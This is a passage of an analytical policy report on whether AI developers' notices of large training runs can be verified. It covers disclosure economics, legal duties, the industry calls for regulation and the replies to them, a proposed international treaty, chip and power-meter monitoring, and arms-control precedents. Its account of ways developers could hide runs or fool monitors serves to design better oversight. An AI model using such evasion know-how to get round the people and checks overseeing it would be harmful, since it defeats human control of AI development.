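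This argument assumes that disclosure does the developer no harm. If sending a notice did as much harm as 15 extra points, perhaps because a rival might learn the developer's release plans, the developer at 80 would face 95 if it disclosed and 90 if it did not, so it would stay silent. The two most worrying runs would then go undeclared. The argument also assumes that notices are true, and a recipient cannot easily recognise a false notice whose figures are consistent.

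The assumption least suited to training runs is that the recipient knows each developer has something to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops this assumption. In his model, investors can't tell whether a company's manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

The example changes if it includes five more companies, none of which has a large run. They would score 0 if the recipient knew this, but they have no run to declare. With all ten companies silent, the average is 30. The developer at 20 declares its run because that lowers its score. The average for the other nine rises to about 31, so the developer at 40 would raise its score by declaring. Disclosure stops there, with four of the five runs undeclared, including the most worrying. Even if only one company had no run, the developers at 80 and 100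 would still do better to stay silent.

The five companies without a run are also worse off, because the recipient treats them as moderately worrying when they are harmless. They would gladly say that they have no run, but a developer hiding one can say the same. Their statements help only if the recipient can check them or if lying carries a penalty.

The economic argument therefore applies better to some developers than to others. Governments can be fairly sure that OpenAI or Google is training something large, so silence from either would look suspicious. They know far less about a newcomer, or about a military laboratory whose chips they have never counted. Even when a recipient is sure that a well-known company has one large run under way, it may not know whether there is a second.

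Grossman and Milgrom's argument also requires that a developer lose something by staying silent. Under the voluntary American channels, a developer that doesn't participate loses no legal right, and the public may never find out. The argument relies on suspicion of silent developers, which then has little effect.

### Notice as a legal duty

A law deals with Dye's problem by punishing silence. In the example, suppose every developer with a run gave notice, so the recipient assumed that silent companies had no run and scored them 0. The developer at 100 would then be tempted to stay silent. But if the recipient discovered a hidden run, it could impose a penalty as bad for the developer as a score of 200. The developer's expected score from silence would be 200 multiplied by the chance of discovery, compared with 100 from giving notice, so it would give notice only if that chance were above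 50%. With a penalty equivalent to a score of 400, a chance above 25% would be enough.

The developer at 20 would need only a 10% chance of discovery at the original penalty. A weak law would therefore prompt notification of the least worrying runs first and miss the ones governments most want to know about. If the chance of discovery were zero, even an enormous penalty would have no effect.

In a 2024 paper, Belfield describes how to build such a duty in steps. First, companies would have to notify the government before a very large training run. As models become more capable, regulators would also require a risk assessment before the run. The company would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, the security of the site and the plans for testing. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to do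 this. Independent assessors could comment on the company's risk assessment or carry out the assessment themselves.

The last step would be to require approval, so that a company could begin a run only once a regulator was satisfied that the risk was low. Some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches already require this. Security rules would tighten over the same period. Companies have little reason to volunteer that their security is weak, and Belfield noted that in 2024 no company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. At that level, a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

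The main incentive Belfield proposes is access to chips. Governments could let only developers that accept oversight build up the large clusters they need. For a company racing its competitors, being denied chips could hurt more than a fine, which it can pay after finishing the run. Belfield would also have regulators halt any run whose developer had failed to give notice, and possibly punish the data centre's owner as well as the developer.

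A developer risks more by sending a notice if it is the first step towards approval. A notice that only informs the government means some paperwork and some loss of secrecy, but one that could lead a regulator to forbid the run gives the company a reason to estimate its compute at just under the threshold, or to split the work in ways the rules don't cover. The later steps thus make honest notice both more valuable and riskier for the sender. Belfield accounts for this by adding audits and usage reports from data centres, so even the case for a legal duty relies on evidence from outside the notice.

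He also expected progress to be gradual, with each institution creating pressure to close the remaining gaps. In the United States, progress instead reversed when the order containing the first step ended four months after the date on his paper. The European Union still has its version of that step.

### The calls of November 2026 and the reply

AI companies themselves called for binding rules on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists them as risk assessments before a company trains advanced models or uses them internally; independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models; embedded evaluators; a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor; and safety thresholds that a company must meet before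 going further.

He argues for a law because companies can refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme. InfoCom reports his view that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If he is right, a voluntary scheme that nine companies in ten follow could still fail at its main purpose. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

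He adds that acting alone puts a company at a serious disadvantage. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him calling his company's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Sending a notice would delay a company by much less than six weeks, so this part of his argument applies less strongly to notification than to slowing down.

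Amodei's list contains no separate duty to announce a training run, but parts of it could hardly work without one. If a company must submit a risk assessment to a regulator before training, the regulator learns that a run is coming. Enforcing a 60-to-90-day wait would require knowing when one model's training ended and when the company first used that model to build the next. In effect, Amodei would skip Belfield's first step and begin with the second.

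OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how far AI should surpass people. Diario TI's Spanish-language report, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, points out that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on these limits among themselves and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI's essay also doesn't name anyone to check whether the companies keep to the limits.

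OpenAI complains that a company that slows down on its own can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. Confidence-building measures are meant to reduce this kind of uncertainty between states, and notices among companies might help reduce it here. But a company that doubts its rivals are slowing down has little reason to trust their notices.

OpenAI would measure the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some kinds of improvement. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Training compute is a cruder measure of a model's ability, but outsiders can compare it with a count of chips.

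According to Ya Libnan, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation". Of the four companies' leaders, Amodei made the most detailed case for a legal duty.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while small companies cannot. He was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves.

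Sacks had already made a different objection in September. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a sympathetic opinion piece, quotes it at length. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead of everyone else that they could slow down whenever they liked without asking permission. He added that they had selfish reasons to be careful, since customers avoid unpredictable models and courts can hold a company liable for damage its products cause.

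The September objection has some merit as a criticism of a company that asks for a law before it will do what it already thinks is right. Nothing prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from announcing every large training run now. But liability and customers' preferences affect products, usually after something has gone wrong, so they give a developer no reason to announce a run if it doesn't release the model.

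Sacks's point about fixed costs is much stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than against notice. A permanent team of outside evaluators would be expensive for a small company, while a notice mostly repeats figures the company has already calculated. A compute threshold also exempts anyone who can't afford a very large run. The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 was narrower still. According to The Decoder, its rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meet a financial test, such as earning over $500 million from AI. This largely addresses the worry about small custom models, as long as Congress keeps the thresholds high.

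Sacks could still reply that rules tend to grow. Belfield openly plans to move from notice to approval, so someone who objects to approval has good reason to object to the first step. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar case against any slowdown by regulation, arguing that it would protect Anthropic from newcomers. Neither Sacks nor the magazine shows that a duty limited to notice would do this, and their objections are to what might follow it.

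### Independent monitoring first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, thinks superhuman AI built with today's methods would probably lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI. Given that risk, they are unwilling to rely on anyone's unverified statements.

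They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt has to cover every country because less cautious developers would otherwise carry on. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Because the two governments distrust each other, each has to be able to confirm for itself that the other is complying.

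The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Company A's run would be 36 times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose such low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep making the same amount of compute more productive.

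At these limits, European- or American-style notices would be of little use. Company A's 50,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^22 in about eight minutes, so a developer could finish a banned run long before a two-week or quarterly notice was due. The authorities would have to approve each run in advance and monitor the chips while they were running.

Scher and colleagues would therefore have governments first locate existing AI chips and track new ones as manufacturers produce them. Inspectors would then monitor how the owners used them. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and developers need thousands for the most advanced models. They include "mandatory reporting" among the ways of finding chips, alongside intelligence work, records of power consumption, inspections at short notice and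 tips from insiders. If an owner declared 10,000 chips at a site that drew enough power for 30,000, inspectors would have reason to visit that site first.

Runs between the two limits would still involve a form of notice, because a developer can't seek approval for a run without describing it. But the authorities would compare the description with what they saw the chips doing, so that the system would still work if some of the notices were false.

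The low limits make the search for chips harder. At the rate used for Company A, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days, and 100 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about three. Inspectors looking only for the largest data centres would miss clusters this small. They would need to account for nearly all the world's advanced chips, including those that businesses and universities bought for ordinary work. Scher and colleagues accept that new AI methods could weaken their plan, that inspections might expose sensitive information, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

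Supporters of voluntary notice can use that admission to argue their case. The United States and China are unlikely to go straight from mutual suspicion to letting inspectors into each other's data centres. Scher and colleagues propose to build up their agreement in stages, and an exchange of notices might be among the few things the two governments would accept early on. The danger, from the institute's point of view, is that governments would treat the notices as an achievement in themselves and stop there.

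### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can detect an undeclared run. Supporters of voluntary notice can accept poor detection at first, because the habits and contacts they want to build are useful even if some runs go unreported. A legal duty requires a high enough chance of discovery for its penalty to deter. Scher and colleagues' agreement requires much more reliable detection, since one successful run above the limit could defeat its purpose. Evidence that monitors can find large data centres but not modest ones would strengthen the case for a legal duty on runs of 10^26 FLOP and weaken the case for a ban at 10^24.

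People also disagree about how reliably companies would have to keep their promises. Suppose six companies each plan a training run, and each has a 90% chance of giving notice, independently of the others. Someone who wants to build a channel would count that as a success, but the chance that all six give notice is only about 53%, so a government that needed to know about every run would miss at least one almost half the time. Amodei's argument about the one company that backs out implies that the least reliable developer matters more than the average one. A good record among the companies that volunteer is also weak evidence about those that never joined.

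A developer may tell one recipient less than another, and a legal duty could make this worse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's and OpenAI's risk reports for revealing things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that legislators could require a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's law alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will produce one document for the law and another for real use. If he is right, a legal duty would make more developers send notices but could make each notice less frank.

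Critics may also distrust the organizations that receive voluntary notices. Sacks disputes the independence of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even a complete notice would reassure few critics who considered its recipient too close to the sender.

Finally, the penalties that work on companies may not work on states. The European Commission can fine a company a share of its turnover, and under Belfield's plan a government could deny a company chips. Neither threat would do much to deter a military laboratory, because its own government would have to carry it out. Confidence-building measures began as arrangements between states, but they depend on governments wanting to reassure each other. Scher and colleagues would hold states to the same limits as companies and let rival powers verify compliance themselves. But the United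 States and China would initially be the only members of their agreement's governing council, so the two governments best able to run a secret project would jointly decide how to respond to one.

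## Whether a missing or false notification can be detected

A developer can mislead the recipient by misdescribing the run it declares, or by leaving out a second run at the same site or a run at a site the recipient doesn't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats second runs and hidden sites separately because they call for different evidence. The recipient has to account for what the chips at a known site were doing to rule out a second run there, but it has to account for where chips are located to rule out a hidden site.

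Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten sources of evidence by whose permission they require. A government can use satellite images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence without asking the country it suspects. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require that country's consent. Having chips report their location or use requires an agreement with their manufacturers. The table applies this scheme to training notices and adds cloud providers' records and the re-running of training records.

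| Evidence | What it tests | Whose permission | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, customs and payment records | Completeness | Sellers, customs offices or banks | Yes, with gaps |
| Inspections of chip factories | Completeness, for new chips | Host government | Soon, once there are standards to inspect against |
| Register of chip locations | Completeness; the site named in a notice | Chip owners, or a law | Could start within a year |
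| Chips that report their location or use | Both | Chip-makers and their governments | Research |
| Satellite images | Completeness, for large sites | Nobody | Yes, above about 10 megawatts |
| Electricity use | Both | Grid company or site owner | Totals yes; recognising training is research |
| Cloud providers' records | Both, for that provider's customers | Cloud provider, or a law | Billing records yes |
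| Inspections of data centres | Correctness of site and chip count | Owner and host government | Yes, for counting chips |
| Re-running parts of the training record | Correctness; completeness if the records cover nearly all chip time | Developer | Research |
| Interviews | Both | Developer and host government | Yes, reliability unknown |
| Whistleblowers | Both | Nobody, but they need legal protection | Yes, reliability unknown |

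### Looking for undeclared chips

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales records are a natural place to start. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite these figures and think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave about a million chips with no known owner. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

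This upper limit is high, since a million H100 chips in one place would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The missing chips probably belong to many owners, but sales records can't confirm that. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch's separate search for data centres covered only large ones and located just 15% of the chips.

Customs and payment records can help reveal undeclared sites. If a region imports far more chips than its declared sites need, Wasil and colleagues would take that as a sign of an undeclared site. But customs officers never see chips that a country makes for itself, and many large purchases have innocent explanations. Inspectors at the factories could count new chips as they leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the number of plants making the most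 advanced AI chips at fewer than 20. Factory counts would still miss the millions of chips already sold, which no central body had tracked when that paper was written.

They suggest a register of those chips, much as Chaudhry did, with inspectors visiting to count a random sample. Alternatively, a chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protect the key well enough against a determined state. In November 2024 they expected this method to take two to four years to develop.

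Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which looks odd on a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

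The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

Satellites are fairly useful for enforcing a duty to declare runs of 10^26 FLOP but nearly useless for enforcing the ban at 10^24 in the draft international agreement, because smaller runs finish much sooner. At the rate used for Company A, a site with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, 29 days for 10^25, and less than three days for 10^24.

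Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw that much. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, few enough that investigators could check them one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring plausible in theory but unproven in practice, and note that detailed consumption data are hard to get.

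### Accounting for the chips at a known site

Once the recipient knows about a site, it can use the site's electricity bill to detect a false notice. In the earlier example, Company A declared only 18,000 of its 50,000 chips. At about one kilowatt per chip, the site would have drawn about 50 megawatts, not the 18 that the declared chips would need. The company could still claim that the other 32,000 chips were serving customers, and the recipient would then have to find out what those chips were doing.

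A cloud firm's billing records, which show the chips and hours a customer paid for, would help detect a missing or false notification, but the recipient would need the firm's cooperation or a law requiring the firm to share them. The records are less useful when a developer owns its data centres or rents from several firms, and some cloud firms are themselves AI developers. They also don't show what the customer was computing. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded that data on hardware use rarely identify the type of work reliably, even when nobody is hiding anything.

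More recent experiments are more encouraging. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites one in which Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a fast sensor to a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another, Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own usage counters and achieved 98.2% accuracy, but this fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when someone had disguised them.

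Kimpson and colleagues wanted a method of detecting training that would need only a single power meter for the whole site, outside the operator's control. During training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and a pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with them. Chips serving customers' requests have no such steady rhythm. Because the rhythm of a real run drifts as parts overheat or slow down, the team used a sonar technique that tracks a tone as its frequency changes.

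In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The team then tested eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective way concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, this approach also required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

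These numbers come entirely from simulated data centres. The meter also responds to other loads with a rhythm similar to that of AI training. Even when the load is training, the rhythm doesn't reveal which model is being trained or whether an undeclared run has replaced the declared one.

Inspectors can check more by matching chips against a list of serial numbers, sealing equipment and installing cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary*, an informal 2026 guide to Scher and Thiergart's report, says such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. Arms control has precedents, such as the New START treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year of American and Russian nuclear forces. But from the outside, a rack of machines that is training a model looks much like one that is serving customers, so Wasil and colleagues expect inspectors to need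 activity logs from the chips to detect an undeclared run. The host can also refuse or delay a visit, and military sites raise harder problems.

Another option is to make large training runs impossible on machines meant for other work. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still answer text queries but couldn't share results quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. But this burdens owners much more than a notice does, because it limits what they can do with their machines.

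### Checking the training record

The most direct test of a declared run is to repeat part of it. During training, the developer records the code and data used and regularly saves copies of the model. A verifier picks two consecutive copies at random, repeats the training from the first and compares the result with the second. If they match, the training probably happened as declared.

Suppose Company A divides the record of its 21-day run into 1,000 stretches and a tenth of them are false. A verifier who repeats 22 stretches chosen at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one false one (1 − 0.9^22), and uses about 2% of the original compute. The company must not know in advance which stretches the verifier will choose. The verifier must also be able to recognise records fabricated to pass the test, which Baker and colleagues list among the problems still awaiting research.

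Developers will also be reluctant to hand over their code and models, which are among their most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, led by Oxford researchers, describes a way round this. While the chips run, trusted hardware would produce a short string of characters from the code and data in use. The string would reveal nothing about them, but it would no longer match if anyone later changed the data. The developer would then take the real data to a neutral data centre, which does not exist yet and which both sides would have to build and inspect. Its machines would confirm that the data match the string, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

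Re-running the declared work tests whether it took place, but it can't rule out a second run unless the records cover nearly everything the chips did. Company A's 50,000 chips can perform 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. To show that they did not also complete an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP in that time, the company would have to account for at least 84% of this capacity. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for more than 98%, and an error of a few per cent in the records could hide the whole run.

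### People who know

A large training run involves many engineers, technicians and contractors, any of whom might reveal a false figure, a second run or a hidden site. A government can set up a reporting channel for whistleblowers without any new technology. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. After three whistleblowers exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, the bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

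Whether insiders would expose an undeclared AI training run depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 people, there is an 87% chance that at least one reports it, but with 20 the chance is only 18%. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures could differ a lot, but small projects are less likely to leak. An informant may also be mistaken or have a grudge.

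In interviews, a recipient can put the same questions to people who would not come forward by themselves. It could ask Company A's engineers separately when the run started and how many chips they used, then compare the answers. Harack and colleagues think such interviews are useful when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high, a developer can staff a secret project with people it trusts and keep anyone who has seen a violation away from the interviewers.

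### How much of this works today

None of the surveys concludes that outside observation is enough. Harack and colleagues argue that satellites and spies can show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what it computes. Even if an intelligence agency learns of a violation, it may keep quiet to protect its source. Because it is so hard to prove that no secret run exists, they propose that declared activities account for as much of the available compute as possible.

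According to one assessment, governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. The assessment uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over several small sites with little loss and that militaries will use AI for secret work. Monitoring devices attached to existing equipment might take several months to build and install, while new features inside the chips would take years.

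Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic, since they think verification of many agreements is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon. But they also say that most of the methods they describe need years of research, and they expect inspectors with generous access to make up for the missing technology. MIRI's summary makes both points and warns that indirect methods, such as measuring power draw, are hard to protect against deliberate cheating. Scher and Thiergart therefore differ from the Oxford report mainly on how much access governments would grant, and a developer that only volunteers a notice gives inspectors no access.

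Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower schemes, interviews and intelligence work the most readily available methods. They expect developers could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and some people worked on several of them. Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford and MIRI reports, and Mauricio Baker worked on both the RAND paper and the power-meter study.

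Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will cover each other's weaknesses. Three methods that each detect half of all undeclared runs would together detect about 88% if they failed independently. But their failures may be correlated, because a government that can keep its engineers silent can probably also control the logs and delay the inspectors.

### What a notice adds to monitoring

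Since monitoring produces false alarms as well as real ones, a notice can help by explaining innocent activity. The following example is invented. A recipient watches 1,000 large clusters, and 300 of them (30%) have an undeclared run. Monitoring raises an alarm at 60% of those. Honest developers also train models, and without notices the monitors have no way to tell their runs from undeclared ones, so alarms go off at 30% of the honest clusters too. The chance that an alarm points to an undeclared run is then:

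(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 46%

Now suppose developers send notices that explain most of the honest activity, and false alarms fall from 30% to 5%.

| | Without notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms at clusters with an undeclared run | 180 | 180 |
| Alarms at honest clusters | 210 | 35 |
| Chance that an alarm means an undeclared run | 46% | 84% |
| Undeclared runs that raise no alarm | 120 | 120 |

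Because fewer innocent clusters look suspicious, an alarm is now much more likely to be correct, even though the monitors haven't improved. Inspectors would have 215 sites to visit instead of 390. But the notices don't help the recipient find any more runs, so it still misses 120. With fewer false alarms, however, it could make its monitors more sensitive.

This benefit depends on honest developers taking part. If only half of them sent notices, false alarms would fall to 17.5%, and about 60% of alarms would point to an undeclared run. The honest developers that stayed silent would cause most of the false alarms and get most of the unnecessary visits.

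A reassuring notice is much weaker evidence by itself, because a developer hiding a run can send the same one. If the developers at all 1,000 clusters declare that they have no other large run, the chance that any given cluster has one is still 30%. If the threat of punishment stopped 40% of the developers hiding runs from signing, the chance would drop to about 20% for a cluster whose developer did sign.

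Notices can do harm if the recipient believes them too readily. The table assumes that notices explain only honest activity, but a cheat could also send one to explain away a suspicious signal. If false explanations cut the alarm rate at clusters with an undeclared run from 60% to 20%, the recipient would miss 240 runs instead of 120 and would be better off without any notices. A recipient that uses notices to dismiss alarms therefore has to check some of them at random, including convincing ones.

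### What a compute threshold misses

Even perfect detection of training runs above 10^26 FLOP would miss some dangerous models, because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If, for illustration, the requirement halves every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, far below the original threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but smaller runs can be done at smaller sites. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete the smaller run in 36 days, while the original would take more than nine months. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden sites to stop working first.

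Proposals differ on where to set the compute limit for training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and methods of checking them. Four would make training illegal above a set limit, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

A model also keeps changing after the main run. Developers train it further to reason, write software or use other programs, and can improve its answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the future danger to come from these later stages. These stages can add important abilities for a fraction of the original compute, and a developer giving notice before the main run can only guess at the result. Even the Commission's broad count leaves out the compute used to run the model after its release. To learn about later changes, a recipient would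 need updated notices triggered by something other than total FLOP, such as a large jump in test results.

The third gap arises when a developer spreads its work over several sites. A rule can count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever it is used, as European law does. Monitoring is harder because a meter or an inspector covers one building at a time. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run. Ten such sites would equal Company A's cluster, but each would be about half the size that satellites can reliably detect. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than buildings.

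Spreading a training run across many small jobs gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of small jobs, because a major evasion attempt would involve many of them. If a run consisted of 1,000 small jobs and inspectors examined 1% of all jobs, they would almost certainly see at least one of the 1,000, but they would still have to recognise it as part of a larger run.

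These gaps make compute a poor measure of danger, but it is still a reasonable trigger for a notice because chips are much harder to copy and easier to trace than data and algorithms. A recipient should look more closely at runs above the threshold without assuming that runs below it are safe.

### A trial that could settle the matter

Most of the evidence on detection comes from simulations, small experiments and expert judgement. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre with many chips. Baker and colleagues call for exercises in which one team tries to defeat the monitoring, as do Wasil and colleagues. Baker and colleagues also suggest that companies could volunteer for pilot schemes.

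A useful trial would combine the two. Several developers and cloud firms would lend clusters of different sizes, each with thousands of chips, for a few months. An independent referee would tell some of them to work normally and send honest notices, and the others to carry out an extra run and either send no notice of it or send a false one. Two teams would examine the same meter readings, billing records and inspection results without knowing which clusters were cheating, but only one team would receive the notices. A third team would search satellite images and public records for small data centres whose owners had agreed to take part, to find out how far below 10 megawatts a data centre can be and still be found.

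The referee would then compare how many undeclared runs each team found, how many honest clusters it wrongly accused and how long it took. On the invented figures above, the team without notices would raise about 30 false alarms in 100 honest cluster-weeks and the team with them about 5, a difference too large to put down to chance. If the team with notices raised close to 5 and found at least as many undeclared runs as the other team, even voluntary notices would be worth using in verification. If it found fewer because false notices had led it to dismiss real alarms, the recipient would do better to spend its money on meters and inspectors.

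## How well voluntary notification promises have been kept

Notices make monitoring more accurate only if honest developers keep sending them, even in years when a rival is ahead. No voluntary AI channel is known to collect notices of training runs, so the evidence has to come from similar promises. States have notified one another of weapons-related activities for decades with no court to compel them, and AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023.

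### Declarations about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. Each member now declares its research centres and biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, policy on publishing research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. The declaration covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. Members send it to the Implementation Support Unit, a UN office in Geneva that they decided in 2022 to expand from three staff to four.

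The highest number of declarations for any year is 113, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) for a UN conference on the Middle East. That is about 60% of the convention's 189 members, and it took almost four decades to reach. Many members take part irregularly. Of the 19 members in the Middle East, 17 have sent at least one declaration since 1987, but only 13 did so in at least three of the last five years.

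Nobody systematically checks whether the declarations are true. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 people about the scheme and found that low participation, doubts about accuracy and completeness, and a shortage of analysis limited its value. Outsiders can't easily check the declarations themselves, because the BWC Implementation Support Unit's online list of reporting states, *CBM Report Submissions*, links to a declaration only if the state has agreed to publish it. The only automatic consequence for a state that stops reporting is that it no longer appears on the year's list.

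The worst known failure was a false declaration. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, recounts that the Soviet Union took part in the exchange while running an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Judged by participation alone, the Soviet Union would have counted as a success.

### Notice of missile launches

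The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, is only politically binding. Its members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. They also send an annual declaration about their missiles and policies. Austria receives both and shares them with the other members through a restricted website.

Membership has grown from 93 states to 145, most recently with Qatar in March 2024 (HCoC Project, *Jordan takes the Chairmanship of the Code*, 2026). Maitre and Meyzonnade report in *The HCoC at Twenty* (2022) that only about a third of members sent the annual declaration in 2005, but more than two-thirds did a few years later. They credit a better website and a short "nil" form, introduced in 2004, for states with nothing to declare. They call the record of states that own missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory" but give no percentage. Their project receives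 EU money to support the Code, so an independent count would be more convincing.

China, Pakistan and Iran all have active missile programmes but have not joined the Hague Code of Conduct. The Code also does not cover cruise missiles, so a member can report everything required of it without disclosing some of its most useful weapons.

Russia suspended its participation in the voluntary arrangement for announcing missile launches at the start of 2008. Arms Control Today (2008) reported that this came weeks after Russia halted the inspections, data exchanges and notifications required by the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That treaty was legally binding, but Russia stopped complying anyway. Russia's separate 1988 agreement with the United States to announce launches survived both decisions. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that this agreement is still running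 and that Russia and China have a similar one, as do India and Pakistan. Each country in these pairs has reason to fear mistaking the other's test for an attack, so both sides lose if the notices stop.

The United States told the Code's then 129 other members that it would announce its commercial and NASA launches but only "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to Fox News' *US agrees to notify other nations before launching ballistic missiles, satellites*. It didn't explain which launches it would leave out, so nobody can tell whether a missing notice breaks the promise. An AI developer that promised to announce "most" of its large training runs would create the same problem.

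A long-range missile launch is hard to hide, unlike a laboratory. States with early-warning satellites and radar can detect many launches themselves and compare them with the notices. Several governments could complain that recent tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice because they knew about the launches. Their statement, published as Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Joint statement on notifications of ballistic missile launches*, called for at least 24 hours' notice.

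### The UN arms register

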